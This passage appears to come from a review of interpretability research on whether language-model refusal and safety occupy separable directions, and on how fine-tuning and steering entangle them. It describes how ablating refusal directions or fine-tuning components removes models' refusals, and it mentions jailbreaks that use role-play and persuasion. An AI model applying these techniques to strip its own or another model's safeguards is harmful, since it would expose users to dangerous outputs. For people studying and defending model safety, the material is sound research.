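| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes in the first three columns average close to zero, but TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. None of these benchmarks measures instruction-following directly, and none would detect the shifts in moral judgment that Siu and colleagues found after interventions on refusal. The results show that refusal is separable from knowledge and mathematics, but not that it is separable from everything else.

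Later experiments reproduced the basic finding. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. That direction could not account for every refusal, because the activations for harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused lay among those for requests it answered. The finding also extends beyond transformers to Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, where it still controls refusal.

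The experiments leave open what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues wrote that its meaning "remains unclear" and that it might stand for harm or danger. It might also have little to do with safety. If it represents only the act of declining, the experiments have found a direction for one kind of reply and do not show where the model represents what it has learned about harm.

### From a line to a cone

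Some side effects of removing a difference-of-means direction could come from unrelated features mixed into the estimate. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used optimisation to find refusal directions, penalising any direction whose removal changed the model's answers to harmless prompts. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, removing the difference-of-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, while removing the optimised direction lowered them by 3.1. Nearly half of the apparent entanglement between refusal and truthfulness therefore came from how the direction was estimated.

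The same search showed that the refusal direction is not unique. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for cones, which are sets of the form

*λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λₙbₙ*, with every *λ* at least 0

where the *b*'s are perpendicular directions. In two dimensions this is the quarter of a plane between two arrows at right angles. They required every direction in the cone to act as a refusal direction, so that adding it causes refusals and removing it prevents them. The coefficients cannot be negative because the reverse of a refusal direction works against refusal.

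They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, especially in small models. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones, possibly because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model). Even so, a five-dimensional cone spans only a tiny share of those dimensions.

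A cone could still be a single mechanism that responds to interventions along several directions. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for refusal directions that also passed their layer-by-layer test of representational independence. They found several that nearly did, each with a weaker effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of removing these directions added up, whereas removing difference-of-means directions from several layers together did no better than removing one. This is fair evidence for more than one mechanism, but the search used the same target answers for every direction. An optimiser can also find directions that work under intervention but that the model seldom uses.

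### What safety fine-tuning changes

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model's activations before and after safety training to find out which directions come from the training itself. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further safety training on 1,300 harmless prompts and 1,300 harmful ones, many of them disguised as fiction or role-play to get past the model's refusals. The average harmfulness of the model's answers to disguised requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

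For each layer, they then found the linear map that best predicts an activation after training from the activation before it:

*x*(after) ≈ *W* *x*(before) + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every activation unchanged. Singular value decomposition of *W* − *I* therefore ranks directions by how much training changed the activations along them.

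The change was concentrated in a few directions. In the first ten layers of the fine-tuned model, one component accounted for nearly all of it. The number of components needed to account for that much peaked around layer 20 and returned to one in the last layer. In the later layers, the strongest component predicted the model's refusals about as well as a refusal direction estimated from prompts did.

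Pan and colleagues interpreted the weaker components by tracing which words in the prompts activated them. One responded to "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and worked against the main refusal component in later layers. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. A third responded to prompts that combine an imaginary setting with a demand that the answer begin by agreeing to help. When this third component was removed, the model lost its learned ability to refuse that kind of prompt but still refused the other kinds. When the strongest component was removed from a later layer, the model lost all the refusal behaviour it had learned.

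Neither removal did much general damage, at least as measured by perplexity, the only measure used. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. On ordinary instructions, it was 7.10 in the original model and 6.59 after safety fine-tuning. It then rose to 7.04 without the main component and 7.32 without the third.

These results are the most direct evidence that safety training changes a model along a small number of directions, but the training was unusual. The starting model already refused plainly harmful requests, so the experiment shows what it took to extend refusal to disguised ones. In the fine-tuning runs, the model was trained to output a label, safe or unsafe, and such a simple task may need only a simple change. When Pan and colleagues used preference optimisation with full written answers instead, the number of components kept increasing through to the last layer.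 They expect more varied safety data to add directions too.

### Refusals of different kinds

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides harm. A user may write an incomplete prompt, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues estimated a separate direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B for each of 11 categories of refusal, six of which concern safety or content policy.

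The directions differed considerably. In Gemma, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53 to 66 degrees), and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety categories were more like each other than like those for refusing incomplete or impossible requests. The true differences may be larger, because 10 of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and anything peculiar to that pool makes them look more alike.

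Despite these angles, adding the directions had much the same effect. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unmodified models refused half of each. With any of the 11 directions added at full strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Rates this high would hide any differences, but refusals of both kinds of prompt also rose together at lower strengths. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect.

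The wording of the refusals did depend on which direction was added. The direction for humanising requests made the model stress that it was not human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small set of features was active in refusals of all kinds, and a larger set was associated with particular topics or styles.

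On a pool of refused prompts from many categories, removing the general safety direction reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87%. So removing a single direction can reverse most refusals, but only if the prompts used to estimate it are varied enough to isolate what refusals have in common. This strengthens the original claim in one way, and also the suspicion that the common part is about declining and not about safety.

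### Recognising harm and declining to help

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this suspicion using prompts that included mismatched cases. They sorted the prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and refused, and harmless and accepted. They then compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

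At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept lay near the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens, activations clustered by whether the model refused, and the same request lay near the harmless ones it answered. Models also refuse much less often without those formatting tokens.

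The two token positions gave two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. Zhao and colleagues reported that the cosine between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weak evidence on its own, because directions estimated at different tokens may differ for reasons unrelated to harm. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not distinguish them.

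Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

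The result for harmless requests is ambiguous because "No" is also a typical word of refusal, so harmful requests are more informative. For a request about making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed it to the refusal-like "No", even though "No" in this context means that the request is harmless. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

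A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, and Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. They also found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more uniform. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* similarly reports that directions for different kinds of harm share a structured space but do not reduce to a single direction.

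The two signals can also change separately. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A detector that reads this signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past refusal, while Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content, caught 17.8%. These results suggest that a model has at least two separable signals that people might call safety, and that Arditi and colleagues' experiments mostly concern the shallower one, refusal.

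### Refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety

If the refusal direction represents declining in general, it should also appear when a model declines because it does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has one topic and one form of request, such as asking for someone's phone number. In the first prompt, the target does not exist, so the model should say that it does not know. In the second, the target is real but sensitive, so the model should refuse on grounds of safety or privacy. The other two are versions of these that the model should answer.

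Son and colleagues computed one direction for refusals from ignorance and another for safety refusals. For each kind, they subtracted each answerable prompt's activation from that of its refused counterpart and averaged the differences. They did this in Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. In all six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

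To measure the shared part, they took the line halfway between the two directions and split each direction into a component along this line and a component perpendicular to it. For two directions of length one at an angle *θ*, the components have lengths

shared = cos(*θ*/2), specific = sin(*θ*/2)

The shared component had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific one 0.32 to 0.39. These figures follow from the cosines, so they add no evidence. They also make the overlap look larger than it is, because even two perpendicular directions would each have a shared component of length 0.71. By squared length, 85 to 90% of each direction is shared, compared with 50% for perpendicular directions.

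Classifiers gave independent support. Those trained to distinguish refused safety prompts from their answerable versions were right 82 to 86% of the time on held-in safety prompts and 81 to 86% on prompts about unknown facts, so they had learned to detect refusal in general. Classifiers trained on refusals of prompts about unknown facts were right 95 to 96% of the time on such prompts but only 58 to 63% on safety prompts, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

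To trace where the two kinds of refusal diverge, Son and colleagues took the component specific to refusals from ignorance in the last layer as a fixed reference direction. They then measured the average shift along it for each kind of refusal at every layer. Both shifts stayed near zero through most of the network and moved apart only in the last layers, where one became positive and the other negative. In the further-trained Llama model, the shared direction made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. The difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what information is available. They describe this as the model first committing to refusing and then specifying the grounds.

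The study kept only sets of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended, which favours a clean result. Many of the topics, such as personal data and document authenticity, are also milder than the violence and weapons in standard safety tests. Still, the result goes against the simplest reading of the refusal direction, that it is specific to safety training. Most of it is a direction for declining in general, which safety training also uses.

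### The claim as it now stands

Those who hold that safety behaviour has its own directions can accept this and still defend a substantial position. They now claim that refusal depends on a mechanism with few dimensions, that this mechanism strongly affects whether a model declines a request, and that changing it reduces general capability only slightly. One shared component produces most of the effect. Smaller components respond to particular kinds of prompt or shape the wording and grounds of the refusal, and a separate representation of harmfulness provides at least some of the mechanism's input. A weight-pruning study reached a related conclusion about how models produce harmful answers.

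On this account, safety training does not have to teach a model what harm is. Pan and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can already recognise toxic content, so a feature for recognising it would not appear in the change that training makes. Much of safety training would then connect existing knowledge of harm to a general mechanism for declining. This resembles Laubrock's finding that post-training connected a representation of truth to the model's answers.

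The claim is about activations, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not find a matching subspace when they looked for one in the weights. Most of the evidence also comes from chat models from 2023 and 2024 that answer without first reasoning in writing. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Llama 8B trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. Intervening on the model's activations reversed 39% of refusals when the written reasoning was held fixed, 70% when there was no written reasoning, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning during the intervention. The new reasoning alone preserved 48% of this last effect after the activations returned to normal, so part of the decision to refuse was in the text.

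Refusal is harder to remove with a single direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a direction estimated at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one estimated at the end of the written reasoning reversed none. Removing a third, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Some developers now also train models to spread refusal across more directions, so refusal may be low-dimensional only under particular training methods, not in language models generally.

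## The case that safety is entangled with general learning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Some researchers therefore doubt that safety has its own directions, since this result would be odd if the new learning and the safety training used different ones. A simpler explanation is that small weight changes along some directions greatly change behaviour, and that all training uses these directions. Safety training would then move the weights along the same directions as training on mathematics, and each later round of training would move them along those directions again.

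Ponkshe and colleagues make this case most fully. They directly tested an assumption behind several methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning, that a safety subspace exists and that new learning can avoid it. Two earlier studies they cite gave some reason to doubt this, because freezing the weights most important for safety during fine-tuning did not reliably keep the models safe. The test covered five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. As candidates for a safety subspace, they used the strongest directions of the two weight updates described earlier, the alignment update (everything that post-training changed) and the safety-only update (fine-tuning a base model on safe responses).

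### Keeping only the strongest directions

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. From each new update they kept only the part along the strongest directions of the alignment update. They measured accuracy on school mathematics problems for the models trained on mathematics, and harmfulness, on the scale of 1 to 5, for those trained on harmful answers.

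The strongest alignment directions contained no more of the harmful update than of the mathematics update. If those directions were specific to safety, they should have contained more of the harmful one. As more directions were included, the share of each update inside the subspace they span rose as it would for a random subspace, and it rose equally for both kinds of training.

Keeping these directions should also have preserved the harmful learning but little of the mathematics. The table shows the results of keeping half of the directions. "Random half" means directions picked at random from the alignment update.

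| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Top half | Random half | Full update | Harmfulness before fine-tuning | Top half | Random half | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 25% | 23% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.51 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 26% | 25% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 3.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 55% | 53% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.81 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
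| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 76% | 74% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 2.12 |

In every model, the top half preserved more of both kinds of learning than a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is most sensitive to the strongest alignment directions, whatever the training is for.

The published scores are slightly less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. In Llama 2 7B, choosing the top half instead of a random half preserved an extra 10% of the accuracy gain but an extra 31% of the harmfulness gain, and the advantage was larger for harmfulness in four of the five models. This could be a sign of something specific to safety, or it could be noise, since the accuracy differences are only one or two percentage points.

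The alignment update could also help with mathematics because post-training had already improved these models' mathematical ability. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on the problems rose from 21% as a base model to 47% after its developer's post-training, and Llama 2 7B's rose from 5% to 20%. Directions that contributed to this improvement would probably also help with further mathematics training.

The safety-only update avoids that problem, and Ponkshe and colleagues report a similar pattern for it in the two Llama models. Keeping the top half of its directions in Llama 2 7B gave 5.8% accuracy and a harmfulness of 3.70, against 4.3% and 3.66 for a random half. This update is the more specific candidate, but its test was weaker because the safety training hardly worked. The training lowered the harmfulness of the Llama 2 base model from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's own post-training brought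 it down to 1.74. Harmful fine-tuning then raised the 3.54 score by only 0.3, which leaves little room for any subspace to show an effect.

### Removing the harmful part of a mixed update

The second experiment is the deletion test described earlier, which removes the strongest alignment directions from an update trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. A developer who had unknowingly fine-tuned on contaminated data would want this to remove what the model learned from the harmful examples while preserving its gains in mathematics.

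Deleting the alignment directions lowered accuracy and harmfulness together. Harmfulness fell about as fast as with random deletions, but accuracy fell faster, so targeting the alignment directions was slightly worse than deleting at random.

The accuracy gain and the added harmfulness sometimes shrank by different proportions. In Llama 2 7B, the full mixed update raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the directions left, accuracy was 25% and harmfulness 2.15, so the model kept half of its gain in mathematics and 31% of the added harmfulness. Qwen 2.5 3B kept less of the accuracy gain (33%) than of the added harmfulness (42%). In the Llama control, half of the directions of a random matrix gave the same two scores, so the difference does not show partial separation. Shrinking an update can reduce harm faster than usefulness in some models, but knowing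 the alignment directions did not help.

Ponkshe and colleagues checked whether the deletions had damaged the models generally. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU stayed at 61 to 62% in one and 64 to 65% in the other, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 6%, which rules out general damage. Because harmfulness changed while general knowledge did not, these experiments show that safety is entangled with the new skill the model was learning, but they do not show that it is entangled with everything the model already knows.

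Averaging over the whole network could hide a layer where the two kinds of learning are separable, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated both experiments on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, projecting the update in one layer at a time for ten layers spread through the network. The projection did not separate harmful learning from mathematical learning in any of the ten.

### Which updates resemble each other

Safety might still occupy some other set of directions, even if it does not occupy the strongest directions of these updates. The third experiment tests this by using Mode Subspace Overlap to compare whole updates. If safety has its own subspace, the updates from safety training and harmful training should overlap more with each other than either does with the update from mathematics training.

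Ponkshe and colleagues found that every pair of updates overlapped more than chance. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update and the alignment or safety-only update should be the closest pair. Instead, when the alignment, mathematics and harmful updates were compared, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most in the results the paper highlights, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair at any layer of any model. When the safety-only update replaced the alignment update, safety and mathematics overlapped most, well ahead of safety and harm.

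The result for the alignment update may only reflect differences in training. The mathematics and harmful updates come from short runs that start from the same aligned model and use the same settings, so they may look alike for that reason. The alignment update starts from the base model and comes from a developer's much longer training. This explanation cannot account for the result for the safety-only update, which compares how close two fine-tuning runs from the same model lie to a third update. The safety-only result is therefore better evidence, although it is still limited by the weakness of the safety-only training, and the mathematics run used five times as many examples as the harmful one.

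All the safety-only training so far was supervised fine-tuning, which could have produced the entanglement by itself. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3.2 1B for safety with direct preference optimisation on 10,000 examples, repeated all three weight experiments and got the same results.

In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the models' activations on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: competition mathematics, harmful questions, and toxic statements about social groups. Activations from the two harmful sets did not reliably overlap more with each other than with those from mathematics, and in some models a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. In one model, they also replaced the mathematics with other harmless prompts, which made no difference.

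This last experiment is the weakest of the four. Questions and statements differ in form, and this difference may outweigh their shared harmfulness. The score is also insensitive to small shared structures. If the activations for each dataset fill 100 directions, one direction that only the harmful prompts share can add at most 0.01 to their overlap.

### Interventions that spread between kinds of refusal

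Safety behaviours might be entangled with each other as well as with new learning. Sharma and colleagues studied this in six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In their removal experiment, described earlier, they represented each of five categories of refusal by a two-dimensional subspace of the activations.

The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, eight layers before the end of the network. Each row shows how removing one category's subspace changed the refuse-or-comply margin. Negative numbers mean a shift away from refusal.

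| Subspace removed | Harmful acts | Copyright | Deception | Sexual content | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |
| Deception | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Harmful acts | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Sexual content | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |

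Removing the platform-policy subspace lowers the margin for harmful acts by 6.71, while removing the harmful-acts subspace lowers the margin for platform policy by only 0.21. The margin is a difference of natural logarithms, so the odds of "refuse" over "comply" fall by factors of about 820 and 1.2, respectively. Sharma and colleagues call categories like platform policy upstream control points, because changing them changes everything else. These categories vary by model. In Mistral 7B they are platform policy and sexual content, and removing the deception subspace has almost no effect.

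The numbers within each row are also nearly the same, so the effect depends on which subspace Sharma and colleagues removed and hardly on the kind of request they tested. This fits the earlier objection that each removal may act mainly on the shared decision to refuse.

Two geometric quantities partly predict the effects. One is the overlap that remains between two categories after the shared decision component is removed, and it indicates which pairs can affect each other. Its correlation with the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.21 in Mistral 7B and 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B, so it accounts for 3 to 18% of the variation in these models. Among the larger models, the correlation was 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, but Mistral Small 24B did not follow the pattern.

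Overlap between two subspaces is symmetric, so it cannot explain why removing each one affects the other differently. In Gemma 2 9B, deception and sexual content have the highest overlap of any pair, 0.69. Removing the deception subspace lowers the margin for sexual content by 7.55, while removing the sexual content subspace raises the margin for deception by 1.03.

To explain the inequality, Sharma and colleagues use the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace. Across the layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, categories closer to the decision subspace tended to have larger effects on other categories, and the strongest effects came mainly from pairs of categories that also overlapped a good deal.

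This second predictor has serious exceptions. In Mistral 7B, the deception subspace is the closest to the decision, at 35 degrees, but removing it changes the margins by less than 0.6, while removing the sexual-content subspace, at 56 degrees, changes them by 16 to 18. In the Gemma table, deception (75 degrees) has a much larger effect than copyright (37 degrees). Sharma and colleagues also found several cases among the larger models where categories farther from the decision had stronger effects, the opposite of their main claim. The angle may help to predict side effects within one model, but it would need to be tested on each new model before being used there.

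Some of the entanglement also depends on the method. When Sharma and colleagues used one direction per category in Gemma 2 9B, removing a category's direction affected that category 1.75 times as much as the others. With two directions the ratio was 1.13, and with three it was 0.82. They used two anyway because single directions had weak effects. Using the same two directions at lower strength did not improve selectivity, because the side effects shrank along with the intended effect.

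The subspace estimates are also noisy, since each comes from only about 60 requests. When Sharma and colleagues re-estimated them from resampled requests in Mistral 7B, a category's subspace overlapped with its own re-estimate by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.31 between different categories. In that model, the estimates barely distinguish one category from another, and the true overlaps may be higher than the measured ones.

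Sharma and colleagues found similar spreading in a second set of harmful requests and in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says. For sycophancy, they compared five topics, and the subspaces for mathematics and science had an overlap of 0.84 in Gemma 2 9B. Like the refusal categories, these topics all fall within one behaviour. The experiments show that a model's refusals on one subject are hard to change without changing its refusals on others, but they don't establish whether refusal is entangled with capability.

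### Side effects on other behaviours

The benchmark by Siu and colleagues covers a wider range. It uses 18 datasets to measure refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgment. After steering one of these behaviours, it scores the side effects on the rest as

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

If an intervention shifts one of nine other datasets by 30 points and leaves eight alone, the result is √(900/9), or 10 points. Squaring gives large shifts more weight and counts improvements the same as losses. Some side effects are improvements. For example, suppressing refusal made two of the three models less likely to distort a user's opinion when asked to reword it.

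Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and promoting particular brands, were the most fragile and worsened by up to 76%. Side effects could go in opposite directions in different models, as with the political shifts described earlier, and two methods of steering the same behaviour in the same model could have different side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, one method of reducing unsupported claims made the model more faithful to the text it was given, while another made it less faithful.

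The interventions did little damage to reasoning. Together with the previous section's results on knowledge and mathematics, this suggests that activation-level interventions on safety mostly change other aspects of the model's conduct and leave capability intact. However, the benchmark's design somewhat favours that result. Siu and colleagues discarded any intervention that noticeably changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, so the ones most likely to damage reasoning were never tested. Without this filter, side effects grew in most cases, often more than doubling.

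Siu and colleagues also tried steering only the prompts whose activations resembled those of the target behaviour. For refusal, this was as effective as steering every prompt and had fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary ones. Some of the entanglement therefore comes from steering prompts that don't need it, but steering selectively did not remove all of it.

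### Taking the harm out of a steering vector

The most direct reply to the entanglement view comes from Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. Steering vectors change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, and they can make it less safe even when the intended change is unrelated to harm. One of Li and Kasneci's vectors is meant only to shorten answers, yet it raised by 8 percentage points the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 7B answered. This looks like entanglement, but they argue that the harm comes from one component of the vector, which they can remove while keeping the intended effect.

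Their method projects one direction out of the steering vector, as the ablation test does with activations, and rescales the result to the vector's original length. Removing the refusal direction did little, so they used optimisation to search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, under two conditions. The corrected vector must produce nearly the same outputs as the original on prompts about the intended behaviour, and it must not cause more refusals of harmless requests than the unsteered model makes. The search raises the penalty for breaking a condition whenever the current direction breaks it, and lowers the penalty otherwise.

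They tested vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power, and the model's awareness that it is a language model. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers. The test covered plain requests and six techniques for getting past refusals, three of which the search had not used.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
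| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect in the three models. Scores for knowledge, mathematics, factual recall and instruction-following mostly stayed within a few points of those under the original vectors, although instruction-following in Qwen 2.5 7B fell 5 points in one case.

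This is good evidence that steering can have its intended effect without making a model less safe. It is weaker evidence that the vector contains a distinct harmful part, because the corrected vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were with no steering. The search therefore found vectors that also push towards refusal, which its objective rewards, rather than only removing a source of harm.

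The method needed both conditions. For the vector about accepting correction in Llama 3.1 8B, the full method changed the behaviour score by +1.75, close to the original vector's +1.68. Without the condition on the intended effect, the score moved the wrong way, to −1.34. Without the condition on harmless requests, mistaken refusals rose by 13 percentage points, and with neither condition they rose by 50. Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable but "tightly entangled" with the directions that carry the intended effect and appropriate refusals.

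Those two descriptions can both hold, because two effects can be separated in this way unless their directions coincide. Suppose one direction of change in the vector improves safety fastest, another improves the intended behaviour fastest, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Moving only along the part of the first direction that is perpendicular to the second still gives √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of the greatest possible improvement in safety, and for small changes it leaves the intended behaviour unchanged.

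The reply therefore shows that Ponkshe and colleagues may have failed to separate safety from mathematics because of the subspaces they chose to test. It does not refute their findings, since they fixed those subspaces in advance and did not search for the best direction to remove. A search with conditions similar to Li and Kasneci's might do better on a weight update, but they applied theirs only to steering vectors.

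Li and Kasneci's results support the entanglement view in one respect. The learned directions for the three behaviours had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, so they were related but not the same. Steering with a sycophancy vector raised the rate of unsafe answers by 10.6 percentage points. Removing the average of the three directions from that vector cut the increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought the rate to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. The part to remove depends on the vector, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed safety direction that serves every purpose.

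### What the position denies

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that, for a given model and set of prompts, researchers can find directions in the activations that strongly control whether the model refuses. They deny the larger claim, which others have built on such findings, that a model has a stable, low-dimensional subspace that encodes only safety, keeps that role when training changes the weights, and can be edited without losing other things the model has learned. Finding a direction that switches refusal on and off in a finished model does not establish any of these properties.

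The abstract concludes more broadly that safety does not reside in distinct directions at all, but the experiments support a narrower claim. They cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, mathematics as the only useful skill, and linear subspaces taken from a few particular updates. Within those limits, they give developers good reason not to assume that fine-tuning will leave safety intact just because it avoids the main directions of earlier safety training.

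## Why the two sets of results can both be true

The evidence for and against separate safety directions comes from different measurements. Arditi and colleagues intervened on one direction and checked whether the model still refused. Ponkshe and colleagues mostly studied the subspaces that hold the largest share of the energy (the sum of squares) in a weight update or a set of activations. A direction can control a behaviour while holding very little energy, and two behaviours can affect each other even if their directions are almost perpendicular. Both sets of measurements can therefore be correct, although some of the broader conclusions drawn from them conflict.

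### High overlap with a clean separating direction

Suppose a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts vary along eleven perpendicular directions. Ten track things like topic and length, and along each, both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Along the eleventh, the mean is +2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, and the variance within each class is 0.25.

The average energy of an activation in either class is

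10 × 100 + (2² + 0.25) = 1,004.25

The eleventh direction holds 4.25 of this, or about 0.4%. Nine of the shared directions hold 89.6% and all ten hold 99.6%, so for both classes the smallest subspace with 95% of the energy consists of the ten shared directions. The two subspaces coincide and their overlap score is 1, which in 4,096 dimensions is about 410 times chance. Yet the separability index along the eleventh direction is

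(2 − (−2))² / (0.25 + 0.25) = 32

A threshold at 0 is four standard deviations from each mean. If the readings follow a bell curve, it misclassifies about 3 prompts in 100,000.

A higher energy threshold would not reveal the difference. Above 99.6%, both subspaces also include the eleventh direction, but the overlap score is still 1 because the classes lie in opposite directions along the same line and the score ignores sign.

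The eleventh direction would be hard to find by subtracting averages. With 100 prompts per class, the estimate would typically be 48 degrees off because of chance differences along the ten shared directions, and it would rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one only about 60% of the time. Refusal directions in real models are easier to find. In Llama 3.2 1B, estimates from separate sets of 300 prompts agreed with a cosine of 0.99, while in this example the cosine would be about 0.7 at best. The example shows what is possible, but it is probably more extreme than refusal in real models.

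Real activations can be even more lopsided than those in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear at a few tokens and depend little on the text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure is 99.9%, so a subspace chosen to hold 95% of the variance would usually be that one direction, whatever the prompts were about.

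Very large activation values along one dominant direction may have inflated some of Ponkshe and colleagues' activation overlaps. They used only the last token of each answer, which avoids the problem if the large values occur at other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text cuts the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share is still 99.7%. Three of the five models that Ponkshe and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen 2.5 family.

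Directions with little variance can matter a great deal. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, kept only the eight directions that hold about 95% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2, and perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. Because this removed the other 760 directions at once, it shows that they matter together but not that any single one does. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a more specific case. Networks trained to compute an easy and a hard feature represented the hard one with less variance, and much smaller changes to the activations could flip a network's answer about the hard feature than about the easy one.

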